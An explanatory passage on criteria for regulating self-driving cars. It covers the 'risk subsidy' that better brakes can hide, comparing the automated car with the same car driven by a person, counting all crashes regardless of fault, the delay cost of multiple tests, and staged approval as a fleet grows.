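The criteria can reveal problems that a total would hide. Suppose ordinary cars cause 100 deaths over some distance, and a newer car with automatic emergency braking would cause 80 with a person driving. If the newer car causes 90 when it drives itself, the manufacturer could advertise a 10% improvement over ordinary cars even though the software has made the car more dangerous. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy", because the better brakes make up for the worse driving. Comparing the self-driving car with the same car driven by a person would reveal the problem.

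They also want a car to do better than human drivers on both the crashes it causes and all the crashes it is involved in, regardless of fault, because a robotaxi that brakes without warning might be hit from behind twice as often as a human driver without ever being legally at fault.

The main objection is that each additional test can delay a car that would save lives. If a good car has a 95% chance of passing each of six independent tests, it will fail at least one about a quarter of the time, but a dangerous car with a 50% chance of passing each test would pass all six less than 2% of the time. The extra tests are more useful if many of the cars companies submit are dangerous, but they lead to more deaths if a good car that fails has to wait years to try again.

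A regulator could reduce the delay by applying some criteria before release and others as the fleet grows. A company can show before launch that it sends updates to a few cars first and can stop the whole fleet in an emergency. It cannot yet show that its cars cause fewer deaths, so the regulator could require that evidence before the fleet expands beyond a certain size.
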